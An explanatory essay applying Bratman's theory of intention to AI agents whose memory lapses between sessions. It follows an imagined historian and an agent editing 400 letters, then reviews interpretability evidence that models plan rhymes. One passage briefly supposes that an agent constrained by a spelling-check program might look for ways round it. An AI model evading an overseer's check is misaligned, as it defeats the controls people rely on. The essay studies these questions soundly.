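# Whether AI systems can hold stable intentions across sessions, context limits and memory resets

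## Intentions for the future, and what a language model keeps between runs

A future-directed intention is a state that settles what an agent will do later and guides its further planning until then. For example, someone who intends to fly home on Sunday no longer considers whether to fly and instead plans how to get to the airport. Much of the modern theory of such intentions comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who has written about them since the early 1980s. He was thinking mainly of humans, but his theory is now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that software runs repeatedly, with tools and files, on work that can last for weeks. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it is an open question whether an agent built on one can intend to do something next month or only produces sentences of the form "I will".

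Suppose a historian and an AI agent are preparing an edition of 400 letters. At the start, they have to choose between the original spelling, which preserves evidence of how the writers spoke, and modern spelling, which would let more people read the letters. They find the reasons equally good and agree to keep the original. After five weeks and 200 letters, the agent's run ends and a new one starts with letter 201. If the new run has access to the finished letters, it has a reason to keep the original spelling, because the edition should be consistent. Otherwise the reasons are as evenly matched as before, and if the new run thinks them through again, it will choose the original spelling only by luck.

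### Desires, predictions and goals

Intentions need to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can, without being irrational, want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both. Intending both would be a mistake, because a person's intentions should fit together into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true, a demand Bratman calls strong consistency. Similarly, the historian can spend ten weeks wanting both the evidence in the old spelling and the readers that the new one would bring, but she can sensibly intend only one spelling for the edition.

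An intention is also not a judgement that one option is best. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that to intend an action is to judge it desirable without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Bratman's objection, which closely fits the historian's choice between original and modern spelling. If the judgement is that the original spelling is better, then nobody who finds the two equal could decide between them, but people do decide in such cases. If the judgement is only that the original is no worse, the historian can judge the same of modern spelling, and would count as intending both. Eugene Chislenko has defended Davidson by arguing that a person faced with a tie can drift until one option stands out. According to the encyclopedia, drifting may work for identical options but fails for options with very different merits, where a small improvement to one still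 does not break the tie. The two spellings look like options of that sort.

A prediction can have the same content as an intention without leading a person to look for ways to bring it about. Bratman imagines running a marathon and expecting to wear down his sneakers, but he does not look for ways to wear them down, as he would if he intended to. He might also intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows that he goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Elizabeth Anscombe's view that when someone fails to do what they intended, the mistake is in their performance, whereas when a forecast fails, the mistake is in the judgement.

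Some philosophers hold that intending to act includes believing that one will, partly because "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Bratman does not claim that the bookstore case refutes them outright. But even theories that treat intention as a kind of belief generally require that the belief guide the action, which a mere forecast does not do. After seeing 200 letters in the old spelling, a model could correctly predict that letter 201 will use it too, even though nothing has settled which spelling to use.

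A person can also aim at something without intending it. In another of Bratman's examples, he plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit the target in both. Trying for each target makes sense because it raises his chance of hitting one, but intending to hit each would be inconsistent with what he knows. The historian is in the same position if she sends her proposal to two presses when only one can publish the book. Hugh McCann has objected that this account multiplies intention-like states. The alternative is to say that she intends both and that the demand for consistency can sometimes be overridden. In work with AI agents, "goal" usually means the assigned task, here a finished edition. Either spelling is compatible with that goal, so having the goal does not settle which one to use.

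### What intentions are for

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people decide in advance instead of waiting until the time comes. The first is that deliberation takes time and other resources, which may be scarce at the moment of action. Deciding early lets careful thought in week one shape the work of week nine. The second is that it helps people coordinate with others and with their later selves. The historian can start on a glossary of old word forms in week two because she counts on the book containing them.

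For this to work, an intention has to shape the plans around it. Plans start out partial, so an intention raises further questions about how to carry it out. Once the historian and the agent have settled on the original spelling, they have to decide what to do with abbreviations, and how a reader who looks up a modern word in the index will find the old one. The intention also rules out incompatible options, such as software that modernises spelling, even if it might save days. Bratman's example is a flight home on Sunday evening. Because he intends to catch it, he has to work out how to reach the airport. His plan to see a friend that afternoon excludes the afternoon limousine, so he compares the cab and the bus on speed, convenience and cost. Finally, an intention normally controls conduct when the time comes. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he at least tries to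 take one. Similarly, an editor who still intends to keep the original spelling types "publick" on reaching letter 201 and continues.

An intention does all this without counting as one more reason for the intended action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bratman's argument against treating it as one. Doing so would make an intention too weak, since having settled on an end would be just one consideration among many, when the demand to find the means to one's ends is strict, and also too strong, since a foolish decision could help to justify itself. Instead, the intention frames deliberation by fixing which problems need solving and which solutions are eligible. It could not do so if the historian reconsidered the decision every morning, so intentions need stability, meaning that they resist reconsideration once formed. How much stability is reasonable requires a separate argument.

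The edition also requires the historian and the AI agent to share an intention. In Bratman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains it, a shared intention is a structure of connected individual intentions and does not require a group mind. Each person intends that they do the thing together and that their detailed plans fit with the other's. If the historian planned an edition in the old spelling and the partner planned one in the new, and neither was prepared to adjust, both would be planning an edition of the same letters without sharing an intention to produce it. The partnership therefore depends on whether the AI agent has the required intentions, both in week one and in week six.

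### How a language model runs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so they are the same after the conversation in week one as before it. The software splits the incoming text into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

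The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. *Context windows*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the data the model was trained on. Anthropic counts the standing instructions, every message, tool results, images, documents, tool descriptions, and the output being generated, including the model's written reasoning, toward the limit. In the edition, every scanned letter and every draft footnote takes up part of the window.

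While it processes a context, the model also computes a temporary internal state, long lists of numbers for each token at each layer, and the next token depends on this state. If the agreement from week one ever existed inside the model as well as in the text, it existed in this state. Software often stores part of the state to save computation, sometimes from one request to the next. But in the standard design the weights and the text determine the state, so if it is deleted, the same model can compute it again from the same text, with tiny numerical differences.

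A session is one continuous run of a model on one growing context. Anthropic describes its interface for programmers as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps no trace of earlier requests, so the programmer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Even on the afternoon of the agreement, the model can work from the agreement only because the software has sent it again. A memory reset starts a new session without that text but leaves the model itself unchanged. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that, for long-running agents, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

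The letters may well fill the window long before week six. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for programmers, describes how tool results, reasoning and messages pile up until the agent reaches the limit or the user is paying for text that no longer helps. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter one so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a method in which the model writes a summary to replace the older turns, while the latest turns can stay word for word. A conversation that already starts with a summary can grow long and be compacted again, so the agreement of week one may reach week five as a summary of a summary. Under some settings the latest turns stay but lose the written reasoning that came with them, so a decision could remain without the reasons for it.

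Anthropic advises programmers to write their own summary instructions when the default ones drop something that a later turn needs. *Compaction*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also lists methods that do not summarise, including deleting tool results and reasoning, and trimming the history to a percentage of its length. Trimming the oldest messages first would remove the spelling agreement entirely. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents lose commitments in these ways.

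Text can also be stored outside the model in records, which are notes, task lists or memory files that a later session can read. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its context, tools, records and schedule. It determines when a session ends and what the next one starts with. Programmers sometimes end a session on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers built context resets into the scaffold.

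| Part of the system | When the session ends | What week six gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same, if the scaffold calls the same model | General knowledge of old spelling and of editing, nothing about this edition |
| Context | Lapses, unless the scaffold has saved the text and supplies it again | The agreement in its original words, or no trace of it |
| Temporary internal state | Lapses; only the same text would bring it back | Nothing |
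| Summary from compaction | Lapses with the context, unless the scaffold saves it | Perhaps a line about spelling |
| Records | Remain | A note on the spelling, if week one produced one and the new session opens it |
| Scaffold | Remains | The same tools and routines, which may include opening the notes |

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, conclude from facts of this kind that agents built on language models are not agents in the normal sense. They argue that added context carries text forward but the model stays stateless, and that any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises the earlier text. They also stress chance, since the same prompt can yield different answers. Because the reasons in the spelling choice were tied, even an exact replay of the week-one discussion could end in modern spelling.

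They are right about the model, but their claim is less secure when extended to the whole agent. A scaffold with a notes file has changed by the end of week one, and the change can affect what happens to letter 201, so the scaffold has state in the ordinary computing sense. It is much harder to say whether such a state could be an intention or could only inform one.

### Three ways to get letter 201 wrong

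Suppose that letter 201 comes out in modern spelling. Perhaps the agent never intended to keep the original spelling. It agreed to do so in week one, but the agreement didn't lead it to consider any problem with the index or stop it from proposing software that modernises spelling. Whether the agent had an intention depends on whether the agreement played these roles in its planning, raising problems to solve and ruling out conflicting options, which can be examined in a single afternoon's work.

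The agent may instead have had the intention and given it up. Suppose that in week four, with the session still running and the agreement still in the context, the historian mentions a reader who found the old spelling tiring. The agent deliberates about the spelling again and reverses its decision. This is reconsideration, which means reopening a settled question. Whether the agent keeps its intention in such a case depends on how well the intention resists reconsideration, and a larger context window would not have helped.

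The run may also have ended without passing the decision on. The week-six session then has no record of the agreement, so it cannot reconsider it, and the spelling is undecided for that session. How firm an intention was therefore has little effect on whether it survives an interruption, since a firm one can be lost with the context and a shaky one can survive because somebody wrote it down. People can fail in the same way. Bratman, on his bicycle, intends to stop at the bookstore and may still ride past it, even though no argument has changed his mind.

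The right spelling would not answer these questions either. A new session might print "publick" because it received the earlier decision and is still acting on it. It might also have weighed the two spellings again and made the same choice, or copied the style of the 200 letters before it.

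## When it is reasonable not to reconsider

When the historian mentions in week four that a reader found the old spelling tiring, the agent has some reason to reconsider it. The agent also has a reason not to, since the glossary and the index already depend on the old spelling. Bratman gave his fullest account of when a planner should reconsider a decision, and when it may carry on, in his 1992 paper on the stability of intention. His central claim is that a person can be right to act on an earlier intention even if she would have been right to drop it had she reconsidered.

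Hinchman (2017) points out that it is puzzling how not reconsidering can be reasonable, because the person about to act seems to be the one who should determine what is rational for her at that moment. His solution appeals to narrative. When a person commits herself, she expects a story she tells about her life to carry her later self along. Bratman looks instead at the drawbacks of reconsidering and the benefits of being steady.

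### What new information does to a plan

If the one available press announces that it will print only modern spelling, the agent has to reopen the question, because it cannot rationally intend to publish in the original spelling while believing that this is impossible. If a linguist writes that she hopes to study the old spellings, the agent has one more reason for its plan and no reason to reopen it. The tired reader's complaint falls between these cases, because it somewhat weakens the case for the old spelling but leaves the plan possible. Such information is a trigger, which gives the agent some reason to reconsider but does not oblige it to. In Bratman's own example, he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. A trigger could be finding at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford one, or learning on the way that a string quartet is playing.

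Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, given what the person knows and believes so far. If the person's beliefs change and the report turns out to be wrong, he thought, there is in general no reason to act on it. This view is attractive because it seems odd that the theatregoer's decision, made without knowing the price, should bind someone who now knows it. The view also needs no special principle of stability, because an intention lasts as long as the reasons for it do. Bratman accepts that some intentions are stable for this reason. But he objects that calling an intention an interim report makes it easy to forget that a new report takes effort to produce, and that the person may have arranged many other things around the old one.

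### Ten chances to change the edition

Bratman sorts triggers by what would happen if the person did reconsider. In a wouldn't-change case, she would reach the same decision again. In a would-change case, she would rationally choose something else. He calls a would-change case "worth-it" if the benefit of the new choice would outweigh the effort and disruption of reconsidering, and "not-worth-it" if it wouldn't. Reconsidering can be very disruptive because intentions become tied to other plans. To reopen the spelling decision in week four, the historian and the agent would also have to think about the index, the glossary, the abbreviations and how to produce a modernised text, and they could not transcribe letters in the meantime.

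Suppose that ten triggers come up during the work, such as a new transcription tool or a neater way of dating the letters, and that thinking each one through takes 3 hours. After allowing for rework, nine of the changes would save 2 hours each, and the tenth would save 8. All ten are would-change cases, but only the tenth change saves more time than reconsidering takes. If the historian and the agent reconsider every time, they spend 30 hours to save 26 and end up 4 hours behind. If they never reconsider, they gain and lose nothing. If they reconsider only in the tenth case, they spend 3 hours to save 8 and end up 5 hours ahead. Always reconsidering is therefore worse than never reconsidering, even though each change improves the plan.

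The difficulty is recognising the tenth case. Spending half an hour on each of the ten triggers to find out whether it deserved the full 3 hours would take 5 hours and use up the whole gain. Bratman says that nobody can regularly deliberate about whether to deliberate without getting "hopelessly tangled up". People rely on habits of reconsideration, which are standing tendencies to reopen, or not to reopen, their intentions when a trigger appears. These habits depend on what happens to strike a person as important or as a problem, so they are fallible. In the edition, each unnecessary reconsideration loses a net hour, so a habit that catches the tenth case still saves time with four false alarms and breaks even with five.

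For Bratman, a habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires exceeds a suitable threshold, even if another habit would do better. If a reasonable habit leads her not to reconsider an intention, she is reasonable in not reconsidering it. If she was also reasonable in forming the intention, it is reasonable for her to keep it and act on it. This is a two-tier form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge things by their results, because results justify the habit, which in turn justifies what the person does in the particular case. The historian can therefore be reasonable even when her habit makes her miss the 8-hour saving, provided that the saving wasn't obvious to her.

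### If thinking costs almost nothing

The three-hour figure is for a human. An AI agent might think through a change to the edition in a few minutes, and the totals change a lot as that time falls.

| Cost of each reconsideration | Always reconsider | Reconsider only in the 8-hour case | Never reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | −4 hours | +5 hours | 0 |
| 2 hours | +6 hours | +6 hours | 0 |
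| 1 hour | +16 hours | +7 hours | 0 |
| Almost none | almost +26 hours | almost +8 hours | 0 |

Below 2 hours, all ten changes are worth it and the agent that always reconsiders does best. Limited time therefore becomes a weaker argument for stability as machines get faster.

*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment on Bratman's paper, points out that reasoning takes time and resources in any actual system. Even a fast system therefore has to schedule its thinking, and the schedule produces some resistance to reconsideration as a by-product. An agent working on an edition's footnotes, for example, won't reconsider its spelling decisions at the same time, whatever its habits are. For a fast agent, however, this stability might last only minutes, and the edition's spelling decisions have to hold for ten weeks.

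Bratman argues that people can coordinate better if they don't readily reconsider their plans, and this argument doesn't depend on how much time or effort thinking takes. If he knows that a friend rarely reopens her plans, he is more willing to arrange lunch with her and to go out of his way to be there. Stable plans also help one person coordinate her own actions over time. Someone starting to write a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she won't reconsider the project every time something prompts her to.

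Suppose the agent working on the edition can think without using any time and adopts all ten improvements. The historian learns that any part of the plan may change overnight, so she puts off the glossary and the index until the end, which adds 30 hours to the project. The agent's changes save only 26 hours, so the project ends up 4 hours behind, as it did when thinking was slow. If the historian could accept one change in ten weeks without delaying anything, reopening only the largest case would still save 8 hours. The strength of the argument from coordination therefore depends on how hard it is for the partner to adjust. Two fast agents that could revise everything at once might lose very little by changing their plans often.

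### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised an objection to rule utilitarianism that also threatens Bratman's theory. Rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences, and particular acts by whether they fit the rules. Suppose someone has made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian will tell her to keep the promise, because the rule of keeping promises does good overall. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". If she follows the rule only because of its good consequences, she seems to have no reason to follow it when she knows that doing so will make things worse.

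Similarly, suppose the agent has a good habit of not reconsidering editorial decisions, but then cannot miss the 8-hour saving. The habit is meant to save time, but following it here would waste 5 hours. Bratman sees this as a problem for reflective agents, meaning those who seek to justify both the rules they accept and their particular actions.

He limits his theory so that a person's habits settle whether she should reconsider only in less clear cases. If it is obvious to her that she is in a worth-it case, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she is obliged to reconsider, just as she would be if she learned that the plan was impossible. He doesn't claim that every reasonable habit includes an exception for obvious cases, because on his theory a habit should include one only if it improves the long-run results, and he can't be sure that it always does.

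This answers Smart, but it depends heavily on what seems obvious. A tired editor at midnight may find it obvious that the remaining footnotes are not worth writing. Bratman's proviso about distrust could allow her habits to keep her at work, but only if she realises then that she is in no state to judge.

### Intending to drink a toxin

In some cases, too, an agent who would follow through against obvious reasons seems to do better. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and she is then free not to drink. If she plans at midnight to change her mind later, she doesn't intend to drink and earns nothing. The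 contract also forbids hypnosis, forgetting the main facts, and giving herself a new reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. So she knows at midnight that, by the afternoon, she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, whether or not she has received the money.

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under a person's control. If an intention were an order people give themselves, someone offered a reward for intending to drink the toxin could simply give that order at midnight. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so a reward for having the intention is the wrong kind of reason, much as a payment for believing something is not evidence that it is true. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers who discuss the case agree that an ordinary rational person could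 not form the intention just by deciding to. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, cites an easier case from Howard Sobel, in which someone is offered a nickel for intending now to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. A rational person could seemingly form that intention and collect the nickel. There is little reason not to hand over a pencil, but a day of illness is a strong reason not to drink the toxin.

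Edward McClennen argued that a rational person should be a resolute chooser, who plans to drink the toxin and then drinks it, because a policy of sticking to such plans leaves a person better off. In his version of the case, the machine also tests whether the person can carry out the plan. The resolute chooser passes the test, receives the million dollars and becomes ill from the toxin. McClennen thought that Bratman's theory led to this result. Bratman justifies habits partly by the benefits of coordination, including coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, and the person at midnight needs to coordinate with her afternoon self.

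Bratman replies that if she deliberates in the afternoon, she can choose only between a painless afternoon and a painful one. Drinking is then obviously the worse choice, and under his restriction her habits cannot settle obvious cases. He accepts that a rational person who foresees this will not get the money. He compares six views to explain where he and McClennen disagree. The last column of this table shows what each view implies for a case where the gain from changing the plan obviously outweighs the drawbacks of reconsidering.

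| View | What makes an intention stable | Should the agent reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim report | Only the continuing strength of the reasons for the act | Yes |
| 2. Interim report plus costs | Those reasons and the cost of reconsidering | Yes |
| 3. Restricted two-tier view, costs only | Habits that aim to reopen only worth-it cases | Yes |
| 4. Restricted two-tier view with coordination | Habits that also bring the benefits of being steady | Yes |
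| 5. Unrestricted two-tier view | The same habits, with no exception for obvious cases | Only if the best habit allows it |
| 6. Intrinsic stability | Something in the nature of intention itself | Perhaps not |

Bratman defends View 4 and says that McClennen needs View 5. He suspects that View 6 lets a bad decision help to justify itself. Someone who accepts View 4 does lose the million dollars, but someone who accepts View 5 has to drink the toxin with the money already in the bank and nothing more to gain. Bratman's claim that a reflective person could not find this rational is plausible, even if she would have been better off being less reflective.

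### Resolutions

Most people know in advance that they will be tempted to abandon a plan. According to Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a book by the philosopher Richard Holton, Holton defines a resolution as an intention together with a second intention not to give up the first when an expected temptation comes. For example, the historian might resolve in week one to proofread every letter twice, because she expects to be bored by week nine. But boredom may change her opinion as well as her mood. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's claim that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement". In week nine the historian may sincerely think that one reading is enough, though she has learned nothing new about proofreading.

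Holton thinks it can be rational for someone who has resolved to proofread twice to carry on without reopening the question, since not reconsidering without new information is a good general habit. He accepts Bratman's test for ordinary intentions and, unlike Bratman, extends it to resolutions when nothing new has come to light. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton adds a distinction that limits the claim. She is irrational if she reconsiders, concludes that she should stop proofreading twice, and continues anyway, but not if she never reconsiders, even though she would have reached that conclusion.

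Bratman proposed that a person should not form an intention that she believes she should later rationally revise. Holton argues that this is too strong if it covers every intention that she would revise on reconsidering it. He gives the example of a captain whose ship is under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and use a single missile. But she expects other attacks to need her attention, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If she reconsidered then, a single missile might turn out to be better, but her plan is reasonable because it saves her from having to stop. Holton's weaker principle rules out only intentions that a person believes she should both reconsider and revise.

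Ginet suggests why this would allow the proofreading resolution but exclude the intention to drink the toxin. In week one, the historian believes that any change of mind in week nine would be a mistake, so she can rationally hope not to reopen the matter, whereas the person in the toxin case believes at midnight that her later change of mind will be correct. This seems right, but it is less clear that the second intention helps. If boredom changes the historian's mind about proofreading, it might also change her mind about keeping resolutions, so her best protection may be a habit that stops the question from coming up.

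### Planners that can read their own rules

Bratman ends his 1992 paper with a conjecture about artificial planners. A designer can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, even one of resolute choice. Smart's objection doesn't arise at the design stage, because the designer only chooses the strategy and never has to follow it when there is an obvious argument against doing so. View 5 may therefore be right for designing machines, even though Bratman rejects it for reflective agents. Researchers later tested such strategies in simple planning programs, most of which had no way of questioning the strategies they were given.

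An agent built on a language model can question its rules, at least in writing. Suppose the historian's standing instructions tell the agent not to reopen any editorial decision after the first fifty letters. The agent can explain that this rule protects the glossary and the index. Then a free tool appears that would obviously save 80 hours without affecting either. The agent can explain that too, so its context now contains both the justification for the rule and the argument against following it. People disagree about whether a language model really seeks justifications or only produces text that looks like justification. But if the text of the argument affects what the agent does next, Smart's objection applies to the rule in practice.

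The historian could tell the agent to bring obvious cases to her, an escape clause that gives roughly the results of View 4. She could also add a program that rejects any letter in modern spelling. The plan would then hold whatever the agent concluded, but only because of the program, and the agent might waste its time looking for ways round it. Or she could look for a model whose training has made it disinclined to reopen settled questions. Holton's notes describe similar training in children, whose parents teach them not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise. He asks how parents would raise children in a world with many toxin cases. By his distinction, such a tendency is rational when it prevents the agent from deliberating, but it fails if the agent has already reasoned its way to abandoning the plan.

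Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, thinks moral resolutions help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. A clever argument for breaking a rule is weaker evidence when the person making it is under pressure to find one. An agent may also have reason to distrust its own arguments because it lacks information. Suppose the week-one session rejected the time-saving tool because it garbles abbreviations, but the summary passed to week four left out that reason. The 80-hour saving looks obvious in week four only because the reason is missing. If the agent knows that its summaries leave things out, it has a special reason to distrust its judgement, and even View 4 would then allow a good habit to keep it from reopening the plan. Views 4 and 5 will often lead to the same decision for such an agent, but they still differ for one that has the full history and good grounds for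 confidence.

The 1992 comment on Bratman's paper rejects his contrast between humans and machines for a different reason. Reflection cannot override every rule that governs practical reasoning, so humans' supposed ability to evaluate their own reasoning does not justify separate standards for humans and machines. Bratman's distinction is easier to defend if it is between the position of a designer and that of an agent, human or artificial, that has to decide what to do. Bratman returned to the agent's side of the question in *Rational Planning Agency*, where he asks whether a planner who reflected on the norms of planning, including stability, would still accept them.

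### Whether stability needs a norm of its own

Some philosophers think that intentions create no special demands of this kind. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, would give intentions a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality and return the main role to actions. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, says that recent work by Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Tenenbaum suggests that no norms apply to intentions as such. He goes further and argues that we can explain how people coordinate their own actions over time without supposing that there is a mental state of intending. *On the Normativity of Intentions* describes a view on which failing to carry out an intention is blameworthy only if the balance of reasons favoured the act, so having intended it makes no difference.

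These philosophers can explain much of what happens in the edition. At letter 201, the agent has 200 finished letters in the old spelling and a partner who is halfway through a glossary. These are reasons to continue, and they would be just as good if the first 200 letters had been in the old spelling by accident. On the morning after the agreement, nothing depends on the agreement yet. If the agent reconsiders then, prefers modern spelling and tells the historian at once, it is hard to say what it has done wrong. Bratman could accept most of this, because in his theory too the value of stability comes from what it achieves.

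The harder case for them is an agent that changes its spelling on that first morning without having changed its mind. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, denies that intentions are reasons but holds that a person must act on an intention unless she deliberately repudiates it. On this view, the agent may deliberately reverse its decision, but typing "public" while it still intends to keep the original spelling is a lapse, even though the reasons favour neither spelling. Broome's requirement is much weaker than Bratman's theory because it does not cover when an agent should reopen a question. But it gives a past decision some standing of its own, which a theory based only on the current balance of reasons cannot do.

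### Keeping a decision and reaching it again

A retained decision is a past decision that itself still guides the agent. An agent can also behave consistently without one if it thinks the question through each time and reaches the same conclusion for the same reasons. Suppose the agent decided in week one to print the letters in order of date. A new session with no trace of that decision would very probably choose the same order, because the reasons for it are strong and a model with the same weights is judging them. Fifty separate sessions might all agree, and the historian could safely plan around the result, but no decision would have lasted from one session to the next. Davidson's comparison fits this agent well, since each session produces a new interim report and the reports match.

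The spelling case is different because the reasons for each option were tied. According to Ginet, Holton points out that people also choose without a best option when they cannot compare the options or have no time to work out the answer. In all these cases the decision supplies something that the reasons did not. Before she formed the intention, the person in Sobel's example had no reason to hand over the red pencil, and Mintoff asks how forming it could make handing the pencil over rational. If the agent loses its decision about the spelling before any finished letters exist to guide it, and four new sessions each pick one of the two spellings at random, the chance that all four pick the original is one in sixteen.

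A real model might not pick at random, because its training could have left it with a leaning. If it chose the original spelling in 95 out of 100 fresh sessions, even though it described the reasons as equal, four sessions in a row would all choose that spelling about 81 per cent of the time without any memory of the agreement. A better test would be a decision that went against the leaning. If the historian and the agent had settled on modern spelling, new sessions that decided afresh would nearly always go back to the original. Keeping to modern spelling, before there were any finished letters to copy, would be evidence that the earlier decision was still guiding them.

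The two kinds of consistency can also lead to different choices when the reasons change slightly. Suppose the reader's complaint makes modern spelling slightly better, but not by enough to justify the disruption of reopening the plan. A session that decides afresh will choose modern spelling, and unless it learns of the existing plan some other way, it cannot take that disruption into account. A session that has retained the decision can treat the complaint as a trigger, and by Bratman's standards it may reasonably go on to the next letter without comparing the two spellings again.

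## Whether a language model settles on anything within one session

A new session can retain a decision only if an earlier session made one. Suppose that in week one the agent writes, "We'll keep the original spelling." That sentence is now in the context and can affect later replies. But a model trained on many conversations between editors could write it because an editor would be likely to at that point, without having decided how to spell anything. In that case, there would be no intention for a memory reset to erase.

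In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that deeper disagreements about language and cognition underlie the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only match patterns. Bratman's theory makes it easier to study whether a model has intentions, because it defines intentions by the roles they play. Researchers can look for each of these roles, such as ruling out conflicting options, in what a model writes or in the internal state it computes while writing.

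### Looking for intentions inside a model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach beliefs, desires and intentions by asking whether a model has internal representations and dispositions to act. For the edition, the model's internal state would have to represent the original spelling, and the agent would have to be disposed to type "publick" in a wide range of circumstances. Such a disposition is relevant to Bratman's idea that an intention controls conduct, but it doesn't distinguish an intention from a mere leaning, since a model whose training favoured old spelling would have the same disposition before anyone had decided anything.

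The philosopher Iwan Williams gives a more demanding list of five marks of intentions in an interview about his preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?" (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*). Intentions direct action instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future as well as the next moment, can be abstract as well as detailed, involve commitment, and shape other plans. Williams draws heavily on Bratman for the last two. By commitment he means settling on one of several competing options and then resisting reconsideration.

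His first candidate is an internal state called a function vector. Eric Todd and colleagues studied models that complete patterns, such as continuing "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" with "down". They found a state that encoded the task of producing opposites. When they added it to a model's processing of the word "common", with no examples, the model produced "rare". The state is abstract, because it applies to any word that has an opposite, and it seems to direct action, because adding it causes the behaviour. A rule such as "give every word its old spelling" could plausibly take a similar form inside a model.

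Williams thinks the word "direct" needs care. A model produces nothing while it reads a prompt, so the same state may only describe the text at that stage. Some philosophers also hold that a state has the function of directing action only if it exists because it directed action in the past, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Much of a model's training is predicting the next word of someone else's text, and it is unclear whether this selects for states that direct action.

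It is also unclear whose intention the state represents. A model predicts human writing better if it represents the writer's aims, so it may represent the historian's intention to keep the old spelling while it processes her message. When it writes the agent's replies, it may likewise represent what an agent in that conversation would intend. This objection isn't decisive, because if the representation controls what the agent types and how it plans the index, it functions as an intention even if it began as a guess about a character.

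Williams's method is to list what an intention does and then search for an internal state that does it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this Common-Sense Methodology and argues that evidence from inside a model is not enough without behavioural evidence. The example of the edition makes this plausible, because a researcher who found a state for "original spelling" at the end of one sentence could not tell from it whether the agent would refuse software that modernises spelling an hour later. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine both kinds of evidence to study an agent navigating a grid. They note that no established method yet exists for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

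### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some of the best evidence that language models plan comes from poetry. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." As Williams explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, a state representing "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. That state made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it, which suggests that Claude wasn't improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

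Anthropic's researchers later changed such a plan while the model was using it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in the internal state that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, next or later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a line to follow "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the technique picked out "fight", and the model wrote, "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then replaced the "fight" component with "light" and left the rest of the internal state unchanged. The model now wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". "Morning" comes before the rhyme, so the planned ending must have influenced an earlier word.

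A planned ending raises problems about means in nearly the way an intention does. If the line has to end in "light", the model needs words that lead there, such as "morning". The experiment also shows that the plan controls what the model writes. The evidence that the model has settled on one ending is weaker. In the carrot poem, states for "grab it" and "habit" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all seemed to have some influence on the line. The software draws each word partly at random, so runs from the same first line can end in different rhymes. Williams concludes that these states bias the outcome without committing the model to it, and he thinks they resemble intentions least in this respect. The competing rhymes are like the two targets in Bratman's video games, where the player tries for each without intending to hit it.

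One could reply that the commitment belongs to the whole running system, and no single internal state has to supply it. Each sampled word stays in the context, and every later word has to fit it. After "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" makes sense and "grab it" doesn't. Similarly, the agent's internal state in week one may have favoured both spellings to some degree, and writing "We'll keep the original spelling" may have decided between them.

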